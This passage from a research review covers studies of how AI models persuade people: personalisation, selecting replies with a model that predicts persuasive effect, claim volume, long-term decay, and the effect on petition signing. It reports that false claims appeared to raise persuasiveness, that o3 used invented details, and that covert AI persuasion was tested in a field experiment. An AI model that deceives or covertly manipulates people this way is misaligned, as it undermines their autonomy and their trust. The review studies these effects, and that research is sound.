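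One of these methods gave the model the person's starting opinion and a written explanation of it. This is close to revealing a mental state, yet it helped far less than revealing mental states did in MindGames, probably because the rules differ. In MindGames, the useful facts vary by target, and a persuader who discloses too many facts loses. In a political discussion, an extra argument rarely does much harm, and people reveal their views as they talk.

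Hackenburg and colleagues had more success with a method like the one Dezfouli and colleagues used in 2020 to steer people's choices. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. The persuading model then produced at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. The method doesn't require an explicit variable for what the person believes. It added 2.3 points for open-weight models, but only 0.6 for commercial models that their developers had already trained extensively.

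The amount of information in a conversation mattered more than personalisation. Instructing the models to give facts and evidence added 2.3 points to the effect of the basic instruction. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found further evidence for this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared in advance. The advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited a model to human typing speed and message length.

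That limit reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims alone predicted the effect less well, so false claims seem to have helped too. This fits o3's use of invented details in MindGames. Making many claims is also a way to persuade that does not require a detailed model of the listener.

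In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), donation appeals tailored to a different kind of reader than the recipient consistently did worse than generic appeals. Appeals tailored to the recipient raised more than generic ones in one study but not in another.

The largest effects in these trials may also not carry over to everyday life. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months later, the models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a field experiment, eight weeks of covert AI persuasion had little effect on political views (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, 2026).

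Changing people's beliefs is also different from changing their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that conversations with AI models raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but found no evidence that the models' effects on attitudes and behaviour were correlated. A system built to collect signatures might therefore benefit more from predicting who will sign after which message than from modelling people's opinions accurately.
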